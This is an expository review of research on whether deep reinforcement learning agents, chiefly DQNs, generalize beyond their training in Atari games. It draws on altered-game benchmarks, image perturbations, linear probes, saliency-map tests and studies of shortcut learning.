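Witty and colleagues published the journal version in *Applied AI Letters* on 17 November 2021, with Kaleigh Clary as an additional author. Its abstract repeats the preprint's findings almost word for word and adds one sentence stating that the analyses focus on the DQNs "that kicked off the modern era of deep RL". This makes the scope clearer, since the 2018 title refers to deep reinforcement learning in general, while the experiments concern one family of agents. The benchmark percentages and the account of the agent standing still date from 2018.

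The wording of the conclusion had already shifted during 2018. In the workshop version, Witty and colleagues call for more experiments "before claims of generalization can be supported". The preprint and the journal abstract replace "generalization" with "representation learning". That is a somewhat bolder target, because it concerns what is inside the network, while the tests measure what the agent does. A network could encode the board well and still assign bad action values to it.

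None of the versions says that DQNs merely memorize. The workshop paper says that DQNs trained on pixels "can fail to generalize", and a single well-documented agent is enough to prove that. The same agent is enough to show that a high Amidar score doesn't imply a general grasp of the game. Showing that DQNs never learn anything general would take a different kind of evidence, and some of the Amidar results suggest that they sometimes do.

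A memorized sequence of moves can't explain the agent's collapse on filled segments. The agent also kept perhaps a third or more of its reward when an enemy was shifted. It should have failed there if it had memorized the right move for each exact screen, since the altered timing makes every screen new. A policy that tolerates some kinds of novelty and collapses under others fits these results better than either kind of pure memorization.

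Tosch and colleagues come closer to the stronger claim. They took an Amidar agent trained with A2C, another algorithm that learns action probabilities, and changed the rule for how the enemies move. The agent still made easy progress at first, because the enemies start far away. When the researchers started the enemies close to the player, the agent did surprisingly well. They then noticed that it was using up its jumps, which carry the player past an enemy. Without the jump button, it died quickly under every rule except the timetable it had trained on. They conclude that the agents may have memorized the enemies' usual routes instead of learning to avoid enemies. This is good evidence about how one A2C agent dealt with enemies, but it doesn't show what the agent knew about the rest of the board, and a DQN may have learned something else.

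## Whether other games and other agents show the same failure

The Amidar study mainly tests one DQN in one game. Researchers have also altered many other Atari games and found similar failures, as well as some clear successes. Much of this evidence comes from agents such as A3C, A2C and PPO, which learn action probabilities directly. A failure in one of these agents suggests that a DQN might fail the same way, but only testing a DQN can show whether it does.

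### An A3C agent on altered Breakout boards

*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) trained A3C on its own version of Breakout and tested it, without further training, on four altered versions. In one, the paddle sits a few pixels higher. In another, a wall in the middle of the screen forces the player to aim around it. A third replaces the wall of bricks with a small group that vanishes when the ball hits it and reappears at another random spot. The last has three balls and no bricks, with the balls launched so that a perfect player could keep them all in the air.

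The researchers compared A3C with their own agent, the Schema Network, which receives a list of objects instead of a picture. It learns causal rules from experience, such as that a ball touching a brick of a certain colour brings a reward. Each rule has conditions that must all hold, and these involve only an object and its close neighbours, so the rule applies anywhere on the screen. In training, the network keeps only rules that have never made a false prediction. It chooses actions by finding the soonest reward that its rules allow and working backwards to the moves that would produce it. It can therefore plan for a new layout without further learning.

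Kansky and colleagues also trained a version of A3C that received object information as 34 extra image channels, to make the comparison fairer. The table gives average scores per episode with standard deviations.

| Agent | Standard game | Raised paddle | Middle wall | Random target | Juggling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, image only | – | 0.60 ± 20.05 | 9.55 ± 17.44 | 6.83 ± 5.02 | −39.35 ± 14.57 |
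| A3C, image and objects | – | 11.10 ± 17.44 | 8.00 ± 14.61 | 6.88 ± 6.19 | −17.52 ± 17.39 |
| Schema Network | 36.33 ± 6.17 | 41.42 ± 6.29 | 35.22 ± 12.23 | 21.38 ± 5.02 | −0.11 ± 0.34 |

The raised paddle is the closest of the four to the Amidar interventions, since it moves one object without changing the rules. The Schema Network scored slightly more with the raised paddle than in the standard game, so the change did not make scoring much harder. A3C scored almost nothing when given only the image.

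But the table has no A3C score for the standard game, so we cannot tell how much the changes hurt A3C's performance. Kansky and colleagues trained it on only 200,000 frames, compared with the 50 million that Mnih and colleagues used for each DQN. They also report that A3C did not converge reliably on a smaller version of the game, and its scores here are the average of the best two of five training runs. A3C may have been mediocre even at the standard game. The results are good evidence that an agent can generalize across these boards, but much weaker evidence that A3C had mastered Breakout and lost that skill when the game changed.

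Another experiment avoids part of this problem because both agents trained until their scores levelled off. In training, bricks of six colours worth +1 and two colours worth −1 were scattered at random. In the test, all the −1 bricks were on one half of the board, so a player who knew the colours would aim for the other half. The Schema Network averaged 5.77, A3C with object information 1.55, and A3C with the image alone −3.80. Kansky and colleagues conclude that A3C had no preference for either half. But A3C may have learned which colours lost points without learning to aim.

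### Launch angles, tunnels and shields

Tosch and colleagues tested aiming more directly in their Toybox experiments. They trained a PPO agent on Breakout for 50 million steps and then launched the ball at 72 different angles, most of which had not occurred at the start of a training game. The agent did well from most of them, though its scores varied a lot. No player can do well from a horizontal launch. With some vertical launches, the agent kept the paddle exactly under the ball and bounced it up and down the same line without making progress, which is not how people play.

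This result is evidence for generalization. The agent had to catch balls coming from an unfamiliar direction, and an agent that had memorized a series of paddle movements would have missed most of them. But the test is not very demanding, because the ball's direction after the first return depends largely on where it hits the paddle, so the agent may be back in familiar play from then on.

Tosch and colleagues used the same agent to test whether it builds tunnels, the strategy that Mnih and colleagues described in their DQN. For each brick, they removed all the other bricks in its column, which left a tunnel with a single brick in the way. An agent that builds tunnels should aim for that brick wherever the column is. The PPO agent cleared one column near the centre very quickly and a few neighbouring bricks somewhat more slowly. The remaining bricks all took about equally long. When the researchers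 watched it play, the ball went to predictable places regardless of how the bricks were arranged.

The agent could adjust to a new ball direction, but it didn't adjust its shots to a new arrangement of bricks. Both results come from the same trained network, so it is hard to call the network as a whole either general or not general. The tunnel test shows that tunnels can appear on video even when the agent isn't aiming for them, but it doesn't refute what Mnih and colleagues wrote, because their agent was a DQN.

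Tosch and colleagues also ran a test in Space Invaders, but it was less informative than their Amidar test, which showed that an A2C agent depended on the enemies' usual timetable. In Space Invaders, the player can hide from alien fire behind three shields. When the researchers removed either two or all three, the agent kept spending its time in the same places. It may never have learned what shields are for, or it may not have needed them. Pressing buttons at random already earns a fairly good score in the Toybox version they built, and they call that version fairly uninteresting.

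### DQN and human players on fifteen changed games

The largest test so far, by Blüml and colleagues, includes DQN. They took agents trained on the original versions of 17 Atari games and ran them on versions altered with HackAtari. All the agents had trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions, so their training included at least some randomness. The researchers trained PPO themselves and downloaded most of the others already trained. The paper's counts vary between 30 and 32 variations and between 128 and 134 human participants. The detailed appendix lists 32 variations and 128 participants.

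For 15 of the games, they also tested people with little practice on one variation each. The scores below come from the appendix.

| Game | Change | DQN, original | DQN, changed | People, original | People, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | Player drawn as a paint roller | 867 | 71 | 115 | 360 |
| Asterix | Obelix replaces Asterix | 10,212 | 3,812 | 1,358 | 20,384 |
| Bank Heist | Police cars replace two banks | 1,064 | 0 | 269 | 242 |
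| Bowling | Only the top two pins | 34 | 41 | 110 | 192 |
| Boxing | Player coloured red | 92 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball coloured red | 123 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Freeway | All cars stopped | 27 | about 0 | 18 | 36 |
| Frostbite | Ice floes lined up and still | 5,431 | 198 | 1,373 | 7,540 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 | 19 | 460 | 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 4,232 | 602 | 997 | 674 |
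| Pong | Opponent stands still as the ball leaves it | 19 | −15 | −15 | −12 |
| River Raid | Firing only at unavoidable obstacles | 14,030 | 757 | 2,407 | 13,223 |
| Seaquest | No enemies | 5,916 | 268 | 2,626 | 12,192 |
| Space Invaders | Shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 | 475 | 238 | 287 |
| Star Gunner | Mountains removed | 59,269 | 50,838 | 2,436 | 2,937 |

The DQN outscored the novices in 14 of the 15 original games, but the novices outscored the DQN in 13 of the 15 changed versions. Their margin was small in Boxing, Pong and Ms. Pac-Man but very large in most of the others. The novices' scores rose in 13 games after the changes and fell in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man.

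The human averages are imprecise because each game had only eight or nine players. In the changed Frostbite, for example, the 95% interval runs from 1,369 to 15,306. The novices were also still learning, so we can conclude little from the size of their improvement. The argument depends only on their scores not collapsing.

The DQN's drop in score in Asterix is worse than it looks, because the changed game offers far more points. Human players' average score rose fifteenfold in the changed game, and the C51 agent's rose from 7,766 to 81,812.

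Some of the other drops have a less interesting explanation. Blüml and colleagues note that agents in Kangaroo prefer killing enemies to rescuing the joey. Once the monkeys are gone, such an agent has little left to do. Learning a poor substitute for the game's purpose is a defect, but the agent might still recognize everything on the screen. Seaquest without enemies raises the same difficulty.

The 15 variations are also not a fair sample for judging how often agents fail, because Blüml and colleagues chose ones where most agents did worse and where they expected people to do as well or better. That choice is sensible for showing that agents can do worse on a variation where people don't, but it guarantees a high failure rate among the agents.

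The full set has 32 variations, but I exclude the two Bowling ones because the DQN scored below random play even in the original game. In 22 of the remaining 30, it lost more than half of its score above random play, and in three more it lost between 40% and 50%. In the other five, it lost no more than about a fifth or improved.

It is unclear how many DQNs produced these results. One figure caption refers to three separately trained agents, but the set-up description refers to three evaluation seeds per agent, which would be compatible with a single network playing 30 episodes. The number matters for judging whether the failure is typical of DQN training.

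### Other agents in the same test

The study also tested five other pixel-based agents. Three build on DQN. M-DQN adds a term to the reward that makes training more stable, i-DQN learns a chain of Q-functions in which each serves as the target for the next, and C51 estimates the whole distribution of possible returns instead of the average. The other two, PPO and IMPALA, learn action probabilities. IMPALA collects experience from many copies of the game at once and has a more complex network.

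The next table shows how much each agent's lead over random play changed (the performance change) on the same variations that people played. It is calculated from the published scores and again leaves out Bowling, where five of the six agents scored below random play in the original game.

| Agent | Median performance change | Games with a loss of more than half |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | −96% | 13 of 14 |
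| M-DQN | −94% | 12 of 14 |
| i-DQN | −95% | 12 of 14 |
| C51 | −100% | 7 of 9 |
| PPO | −97% | 12 of 14 |
| IMPALA | −85% | 9 of 14 |

The failure is not specific to Q-learning. The improvements to DQN also did little to prevent it, even though M-DQN scored higher than DQN in most of the original games.

The agents didn't all fail on the same changes, though. In Amidar, the DQN coped much better with enemies drawn as pigs than with a player drawn as a paint roller. The i-DQN agent did the opposite, keeping 529 of 666 points with the paint roller but falling to 70 with the pigs. Each agent seems to have depended on the appearance of a different character, and a researcher who had tried only one variation would have drawn the wrong conclusion about one of the agents.

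IMPALA appears to be the exception, because Blüml and colleagues report that its average score across the variations stayed above a human expert's. But they also report that it lost more than 50% in 10 of the 15 games, including Bowling. Its average stayed high because it started far above the expert in some games. In Breakout with the red paddle and ball, its score fell by three quarters, from 303 to 76, but was still two and a half times the expert's 30.5. In Space Invaders with the moved shields, it scored 8,252 against the expert's 1,669. It scored zero in the changed versions of Bank Heist, Frostbite, Kangaroo and Seaquest. Enough games remain at several times the expert's score to keep even an interquartile mean above human level, so an average relative to human scores is a poor way to detect this kind of failure.

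IMPALA still coped better than the other agents. In Pong, it lost only 10% of its lead when the opponent stood still, while the others lost between 70% and 93%. In Freeway, it made 35 crossings with all the cars stopped, compared with 33 in the original game. Agents in the DQN family made none or almost none when the cars were stopped.

It is unclear why IMPALA did better. Blüml and colleagues first say that changing the architecture matters more than changing the algorithm, but later suggest that the cause is probably IMPALA's way of correcting for outdated experience, together with its distributed data collection and smoother updates. Their experiment can't separate these explanations because IMPALA differs from the other agents in both architecture and algorithm. The PPO results could have helped, but the paper's main text says PPO used the standard DQN network, while the appendix says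 it used an IMPALA-style one. If the appendix is right, the network alone can't explain IMPALA's advantage, because PPO did about as badly as DQN.

### Moving the shields by a pixel

The smallest change in the study moves the shields in Space Invaders one or three pixels to the right. Blüml and colleagues remark that people often don't notice it. The shift is even smaller in the network's input, which is 84 pixels wide, compared with 160 for the original screen. One pixel on the screen becomes about half a pixel in the input, and three become about one and a half.

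| Agent | Original | Shields moved 1 pixel | Shields moved 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4,173 | 1,314 | 475 |
| M-DQN | 6,183 | 2,863 | 820 |
| i-DQN | 3,225 | 3,853 | 1,037 |
| PPO | 1,406 | 1,533 | 1,158 |
| IMPALA | 11,514 | 10,415 | 8,252 |
| Random play | 138 | 118 | 126 |

The DQN lost over two thirds of its score after a one-pixel shift and nearly nine tenths after a three-pixel shift. Its scores vary a lot from game to game, and the 95% intervals for the original (2,305 to 7,020) and the one-pixel shift (949 to 2,302) almost overlap. The interval for the three-pixel shift (322 to 684) is clearly below the original's.

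This is one of the most useful results to compare with Amidar. The change to the game's state is about as small as possible. The aliens behave as before, the rules are the same, and the player's best strategy has hardly changed. The people who played the changed game did no worse than before.

All three value-based agents lost a large part of their scores at three pixels, while PPO and IMPALA lost much less. Q-learning may explain the difference, since small errors can reverse a close ranking of actions. Another possible explanation, at least for PPO, is that its original score in this game was a third of the DQN's, so it had far fewer points to lose, and an agent that has learned only a basic way of playing may also depend less on exact positions. One game isn't enough to decide between these explanations.

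### PPO in the rewritten games

In the newest results, from JAXtari, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 rewritten games and tested them on each game's ready-made modifications. They trained three agents per game for 10 million steps, a fifth as long as in the 2025 study, and used no sticky actions. Performance fell under most modifications and rarely improved. In several games, an agent failed after a simplification or a change of figures that didn't affect play.

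This supports the 2025 findings in a different set of programs, with agents that the researchers trained themselves from three seeds. It also shows that the earlier failures weren't a side effect of overwriting a console's memory, because JAXtari makes its changes in the game's code.

The overall pattern is hard to interpret, however, because some of the modifications would lower almost any agent's score. One version of Asteroids penalizes shooting. One version of Beam Rider gives the player a single life and never grants another, and a different one doubles the enemies' speed. An agent that has always earned points by shooting has had no chance to learn that shots now lose points, so its lower score in that game doesn't show whether it understood the original. Only the results for simplifications and changes of appearance bear on generalization, and none of them concerns a DQN.

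### Brightness, blur and small rotations

Changing only the picture is a separate kind of test, because the right action stays the same. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, applied such changes to value-based agents on five Atari games. The changes, which require no knowledge of the network, include adjusting brightness and contrast, blurring, rotating the picture by 1.4 to 5 degrees, and shifting it by one or two pixels. For comparison, Korkmaz ran a standard adversarial attack, which uses the network to compute the smallest change that will alter the agent's action.

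The figures below are the share of its normal score that the agent lost.

| Game | Computed attack | Brightness and contrast | Blur | Rotation | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 0.982 | 0.966 | 0.979 | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| James Bond | 0.451 | 0.913 | 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.865 |
| Pong | 0.995 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| River Raid | 0.928 | 0.951 | 0.946 | 0.942 | 0.935 |
| Time Pilot | 0.567 | 0.663 | 0.589 | 0.581 | 0.623 |

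The simple changes lowered scores about as much as the computed attack did, and considerably more in James Bond. In that game, a mild brightness change cut the agent's score by 91%. It multiplied each pixel's value by 0.9 and added 20, so a value of 100 became 110. This change was much harder to see than the attack. On a measure of how different two pictures look to people, the brightened screen was 0.011 from the original, compared with 0.262 for the attacked screen.

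Some settings were harsher. In River Raid, Korkmaz multiplied each pixel value by 2.4 and subtracted 275. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, this turns everything darker than about 115 black, which few people would call imperceptible. The settings also differ between games, from 1.4 degrees of rotation in Bank Heist to 5 in Time Pilot, which suggests that Korkmaz chose them partly for their effect. The table is therefore stronger evidence that harmful small changes are easy to find than that any small change is harmful.

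One proposed remedy is adversarial training, in which the agent learns from pictures already altered by computed attacks. Korkmaz tested a double DQN trained with one such method, which mathematically guarantees robustness against small perturbations. This agent was more vulnerable than ordinarily trained agents to several of the natural changes. The guarantee covers tiny adjustments to individual pixels, but not a two-degree rotation, which moves every edge in the picture.

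Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a reason inside the networks. For each state in a game, the method finds the change to the picture that would most quickly turn the network away from its preferred action. It then extracts the pattern that these changes most share across the game. The robustly trained networks also had sensitive patterns, but these differed from those of ordinary networks and fluctuated far more over time, so adversarial training had apparently moved the weak points instead of removing them.

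### The evidence on DQNs alone

Among the studies of altered games, the DQN results of Blüml and colleagues are the strongest evidence here because they cover many games and a standard agent. In 15 of the 16 games other than Bowling, at least one change eliminated more than half of the DQN's lead over random play. The exception was Star Gunner. The failure in Amidar is therefore not specific to that game or to the program that Witty and colleagues wrote.

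The evidence is strongest for changes of appearance. Seven of the 32 variations only redraw or recolour something, and the DQN lost more than half of its lead in five of them. The networks receive greyscale images, so a new colour changes only the brightness. New colours in River Raid cut the DQN's score from 14,030 to 439, well below the 1,476 that random play earned on the same screens. In Breakout, recolouring the bricks did no harm, but recolouring the paddle and ball severely hurt performance. These failures show that the DQN could no longer recognize what was on the screen, but they are weaker evidence about whether it had learned how the game works.

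There is much less evidence about rearranged situations under unchanged rules, which is what Witty and colleagues tested. The moved shields are the best example. Another is a variation of Boxing that switches the two fighters' positions, where the DQN's average winning margin fell from 92 to 47, but it still won comfortably. In the altered mazes of Ms. Pac-Man, it lost at least 90% of its lead, though people also did worse in the one altered maze they tried. The human starts of Nair and colleagues cover far more games, but those are off-policy states, and a DQN's scores from them fell much less in most games than in Amidar.

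Many of the remaining variations change how the game behaves, so a poor score there shows that the DQN did not adapt to new rules without training. This is a more demanding test, but the DQN sometimes passed it. When the flying enemies in Star Gunner were held still, the DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031, while PPO's fell from 29,288 to 4,244. An agent that had merely memorized the original game would be unlikely to quadruple its score in the changed version.

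## Finding where the failure lies

A low score on an altered board shows that the agent chose badly, but not which part of the network failed. The convolutional layers may not have encoded the change. They may have encoded it, but the later layers computed the wrong values from their output. Or the agent may have relied on a shortcut, a cue that predicted the right action in training but was not the reason it was right. Only the first of these would mean that the DQN's encoding of the game lacks information required for a good decision.

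### Distances in the last layer

Witty and colleagues measured how far the activations of the DQN's last layer in their test states were from those in training states. The distances were largest for the filled segments and the moved player, the two conditions in which the agent played worst. The researchers say the agent does not "recognize" these states and infer that its learned representation is inconsistent with those parts of the game.

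The distances show that some trace of the filled segment reached the last layer, which rules out the explanation that the network failed to detect it. If the segment had gone undetected, the altered board would have produced the same activations as the normal one, and the agent would have made its usual first moves. The distances also suggest that the output weights, which turn activations into Q-values, received patterns they had not been fitted to in training.

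The convolutional features may still contain the information, because the fully connected layer that follows them has separate weights for each position. Suppose a filter responds correctly to a filled segment wherever it appears, and that in normal play one corner segment is filled only late in the game. During training, the fully connected layer has then combined the filter's response at that corner only with responses typical of a nearly finished board. If the same response occurs at the start of a game, the combination may be far from anything in training, even though every filter has responded correctly. Measuring distances at the output of the convolutional layers would help show where the unfamiliarity begins.

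Distance also doesn't separate differences that affect the agent's choice from those that don't. A large change in the activations could add the same amount to every Q-value and leave the choice unchanged, while a much smaller change in another direction could reverse it. Bad play may also cause some of the distance. If the comparison included later states of each episode, an agent that stood still would keep producing screens it never saw in training.

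Witty and colleagues also mention the opposite possibility, that a network could play badly because it conflates states that differ in important ways. There is some evidence of this in DQNs. *Learning Distinguishable Representations in Deep Q-Networks for Linear Transfer* (2025) reports that, at the end of training, an ordinary DQN's representations of different states had a correlation of 0.95 in Space Invaders, 0.96 in Asterix and 0.43 in Breakout. Adding a penalty for such correlation brought all three below 0.1.

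But representations can be very similar and still distinguish the states. Two states with activations (10, 0) and (10, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, and an output weight on the second unit can separate them perfectly. The distance between representations, whether large or small, doesn't show whether the network has the information it needs.

### Retraining on frozen layers

A more direct way to test the convolutional features is to keep them fixed and train new layers on top. If the new layers learn to play well, the features must contain enough information. Witty and colleagues froze the convolutional layers of their Amidar agents and retrained the fully connected layers for 25 million steps, about half as long as the original training. During retraining, the enemies chose their paths based on the track around them instead of following the timetable.

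The agents that had coped better with altered boards did not consistently earn more reward after this retraining. Witty and colleagues contrast this with computer vision, where networks that generalize better also tend to have features that transfer better. Whatever helped those agents on altered boards may have been in the fully connected layers, which the retraining replaced. However, each kind of agent came from a single training run, and adapting to new enemy movement is a different problem from handling a filled segment. Even excellent features for showing which segments remain could be of little use for avoiding an enemy that moves in a new way.

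Good play after retraining would not have shown that the original training produced useful features either. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) gave the three convolutional layers of the 2015 DQN random weights, froze them, and trained only the later layers with PPO. Three such agents averaged 14.1, 18.4 and 18.7 points in Pong, where the maximum is 21. Three agents trained in the usual way under the same conditions averaged 14.4, 20.5 and 20.6.

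Random filters evidently preserve enough information from a Pong screen for later layers to play the game. The Amidar experiment would therefore need a control with random convolutional layers, retrained for the same 25 million steps. Only an advantage over that control would be evidence that the first round of training had produced useful features.

Norton's Breakout agents also show that a network can fail in a changed game even when its convolutional layers have not overfitted. Three agents trained in the deterministic game with frozen random convolutional layers lost between 41% and 93% of their reward when Norton introduced sticky actions. Since those layers had learned nothing, the later layers must have overfitted to the deterministic game. Other agents with frozen random layers learned to play competently when sticky actions were introduced gradually during training, so random features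 can support competent play under the new rule.

For a failure like the one in Amidar, the most useful version of this test would retrain the later layers on boards with filled segments and then try them on new boards of the same kind. Success would mean the frozen features were adequate and the original later layers had used them badly. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the retraining might have been too short.

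### What a linear probe can decode

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a fact about the game, such as the ball's height, from a network's activations. The network stays fixed. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that fact in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, worked out which memory cells hold the important variables in 22 Atari games, which gave them correct labels for every frame. They mainly compared ways of learning features without rewards, but in an appendix they also probed PPO agents trained for 50 million frames. The table below gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 for perfect prediction. The last column gives the scores of a network trained directly on the labels, to indicate what is attainable.

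| Game | Guessing the commonest value | Untrained random network | Trained PPO agent | Network trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Pong | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Space Invaders | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| Tennis | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
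| Mean of 22 games | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.78 |

The probes did worse on the trained agent's features than on those of an untrained network in 20 of the 22 games. Training had apparently discarded information about the game, or stored it in a form from which the probes could not recover it. This is unsurprising in Montezuma's Revenge, because the agent never scored and so had no reward to learn from. But in Pong the agent won by the maximum 21 points, and the probes still recovered almost nothing about where the ball and paddles were.

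The Pong result shows how easily a probe can underestimate a network, since the agent must have used information from the screen to win so convincingly. Each probe had to predict the exact value of a variable out of 256 possibilities, so a prediction one pixel off counted as wrong. An agent can play Pong knowing only that the ball is slightly above the paddle, but the scoring doesn't count such approximate knowledge. A probe also misses information that the network stores in a nonlinear form. The results are weak evidence about what a DQN encodes, because they concern PPO and Anand and colleagues call them preliminary.

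A successful probe can mislead in the other direction, because the network may not use the information that the probe decodes. For example, the untrained network's features supported better predictions than the trained agent's did, but no policy was using them. Likewise, a trained DQN's activations might encode exactly which Amidar segments are filled, while its output layer doesn't use that information or combines it wrongly.

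To test whether a network uses certain activations, researchers have to change them and watch what the agent does. Norton found that only 5, 7 and 11 of the 64 units in the first fully connected layer were active in the frozen Pong agents. Setting those units to zero dropped every agent to −21, the worst possible score. This shows that the agents' play depended on those units, but it doesn't show which facts about the game the units carried. In the ordinarily trained agents all 64 units were active, so the same procedure blanked the entire layer, and we can learn very little from their collapse.

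### States that a DQN treats as alike

Another way to study a network's features is to see which states it represents similarly. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) did this in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, using DQN and PPO agents that had the same network up to the output layers. Both learned to find a goal in a maze that requires six left-or-right choices.

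The researchers compared two kinds of similarity between states. States can share a best action, or they can be equivalent in the structure of the task, like two mirror-image corridors where turning left in one corresponds to turning right in the other. Formally, such a symmetry consists of a map $g_s$ on states and a map $g_a$ on actions that leave the transition probabilities and rewards unchanged:

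$$P(s,a,s') = P(g_s s,\ g_a a,\ g_s s') \qquad r(s,a) = r(g_s s,\ g_a a)$$

The DQN had similar activations for structurally equivalent states, while PPO had similar activations for states with the same best action. The two groupings overlap only slightly, since about 30% of all pairs of states share a best action and only 5% of those pairs are structurally equivalent.

DQN and PPO also collect their training data differently, so Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent with Deep SARSA, which learns values like DQN but trains on its own current play like PPO. Its features resembled the DQN's, which is good evidence that the grouping came from learning values rather than from the replay memory. The researchers found the same general pattern in Pong, where they used mirrored screens as approximately equivalent states.

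This is some of the best evidence that a DQN's features can reflect how a task works. But Halvagal and colleagues note that the value function in the maze has the same symmetry as the task, so equivalent states also have equal values. The DQN may have grouped states by expected reward, as a DQN seemed to in the 2015 map of Space Invaders. In Amidar, two boards could have the same expected reward but require opposite moves, and a network that represented them almost identically would be prone to mistakes. The analysis also covered a maze the agents had mastered, so it doesn't show what happens to the grouping in unreachable states.

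### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Pong provides the clearest example of a shortcut. The game moves the opponent's paddle toward the ball's height. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) reports a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle over 100,000 frames played by a random agent. An agent can therefore position its own paddle by copying the opponent's. The ball also flickers on screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable cue.

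The researchers discovered this using an agent whose decisions people can read, because it chooses actions with a decision tree over named quantities, such as the distance between two objects. In Pong, the tree compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The performance of PPO agents with the usual convolutional network fell to the level of random play, and that of DQN agents dropped similarly.

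Hiding the opponent also removes an object that was on every training screen, and the network might fail for that reason alone. Freezing the opponent's paddle avoids this problem because the paddle stays in full view. Blüml and colleagues explain that the edit reads the memory cell for the ball's horizontal speed. While the value is positive, the ball is moving towards the agent, and the tool keeps overwriting the opponent's vertical position with its previous value. This gives the opponent no advantage, yet the change cut the DQN's score from 19 to −15.

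Freezing the opponent's paddle gave strong evidence that the DQN depends on the opponent's movement, but how it uses that movement remains somewhat uncertain. Training never produced a moving ball beside a stationary paddle, and this unfamiliar combination could also disrupt a network that had relied on both objects appropriately. A more precise test would put the opponent's paddle at various wrong heights while the ball approaches. An agent that copies the opponent should move its own paddle to matching wrong heights, whereas one disrupted by the unfamiliar state should miss in no particular direction.

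The shortcut also doesn't show that the ball is missing from the DQN's features. The convolutional layers could encode the ball's position while the later layers give it too little weight. Winning without the shortcut is possible, since Delfosse and colleagues found that a version of their readable agent with no access to the opponent's position could play Pong whether the opponent was visible or hidden.

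Saliency maps, which colour each part of the screen according to how strongly it affects the network's output, had made the agents look better. For both PPO and DQN agents, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from a player who watches the ball. But they show only that a region matters, not what information the network takes from it. An agent could use the ball's horizontal position to time its moves and the opponent's paddle to find the right height, and the maps would still highlight all three objects.

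### Testing what saliency maps suggest

Researchers had relied quite heavily on saliency maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used these maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Using A2C agents, Atrey and colleagues tested three explanations of this kind by changing the game itself in Toybox. They contrast this with saliency methods, which blur or mask part of the picture. That produces screens the game could never draw, and the network's response to such a screen may mean little.

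In Breakout, the saliency around a tunnel in the bricks depended on where the tunnel was, so it was poor evidence that the agent could recognize tunnels in general. High saliency there had seemed to support the popular idea that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If that were the reason, the saliency should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead, it weakened when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and strengthened when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern.

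In Amidar, the score displayed at the edge of the screen was often as salient as the player. Because the game is deterministic, an agent could use the score to tell how far along its usual route it is. Atrey and colleagues altered only the displayed number, either resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, holding it fixed, or making it count down from 3,000. The changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually by getting it killed earlier, and the resets and random numbers were clearly harmful. Yet the score's saliency hardly differed from its saliency in the normal game. The saliency map correctly showed that the score mattered, but it could not show which changes would hurt the agent.

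**Enemies near the player in Amidar.** An enemy's saliency was at most weakly related to its distance from the player. When the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, the correlation was practically zero, between −0.06 and 0.04. Enemies had looked more salient when they were close, as if the agent had learned to watch for danger, but this was mostly an impression from watching the game. These results do not prove that the agent ignored nearby enemies, because the researchers tested the saliency map and not the agent's moves.

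The score result matters most for the question of memorization, because no good player needs the score to decide where to go. It might also help explain why a filled segment is so harmful, although nobody has shown that the DQN used the score at all. The score stays too low even after the player has passed the segment, so a DQN that used it to track progress would misjudge its progress for the rest of the game. This cannot explain the episodes in which the DQN stood still without covering a single segment, because the score was then still zero, as at any normal start.

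Irrelevant inputs tend to influence a network's output. Senapati and Hanna (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, added 40 irrelevant variables to the inputs of agents learning simulated movement tasks, and three standard algorithms performed worse. They also prove, for linear regression, that irrelevant inputs slow learning even with unlimited data. In small artificial decision problems, a DQN estimated the optimal Q-values more accurately when it could learn to scale down individual inputs. The irrelevant inputs in these tasks are always irrelevant, whereas a pixel in Amidar may show an enemy at one moment and nothing important at the next. The results therefore support a general tendency but do not identify the cause of the failure in Amidar.

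### Learning from another agent's play

The remaining possibility is that the features are adequate but the network computes bad values from them. Ordinary training hides such errors, because an agent that overrates an action soon tries it and corrects the estimate. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed this correction by training two double DQNs together. The active agent played the game and learned from its own experience. The passive agent had the same architecture and trained on the same experiences in the same order, but never chose an action during training.

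When the researchers let the passive agent play 57 Atari games, it generally did far worse than the active one, though easy games such as Pong were partial exceptions. After 100 million steps of training, the two networks assigned the highest value to different actions in more than 75% of the states the active agent visited. Their value estimates tended to be similar for the action the active agent chose and less similar for the alternatives.

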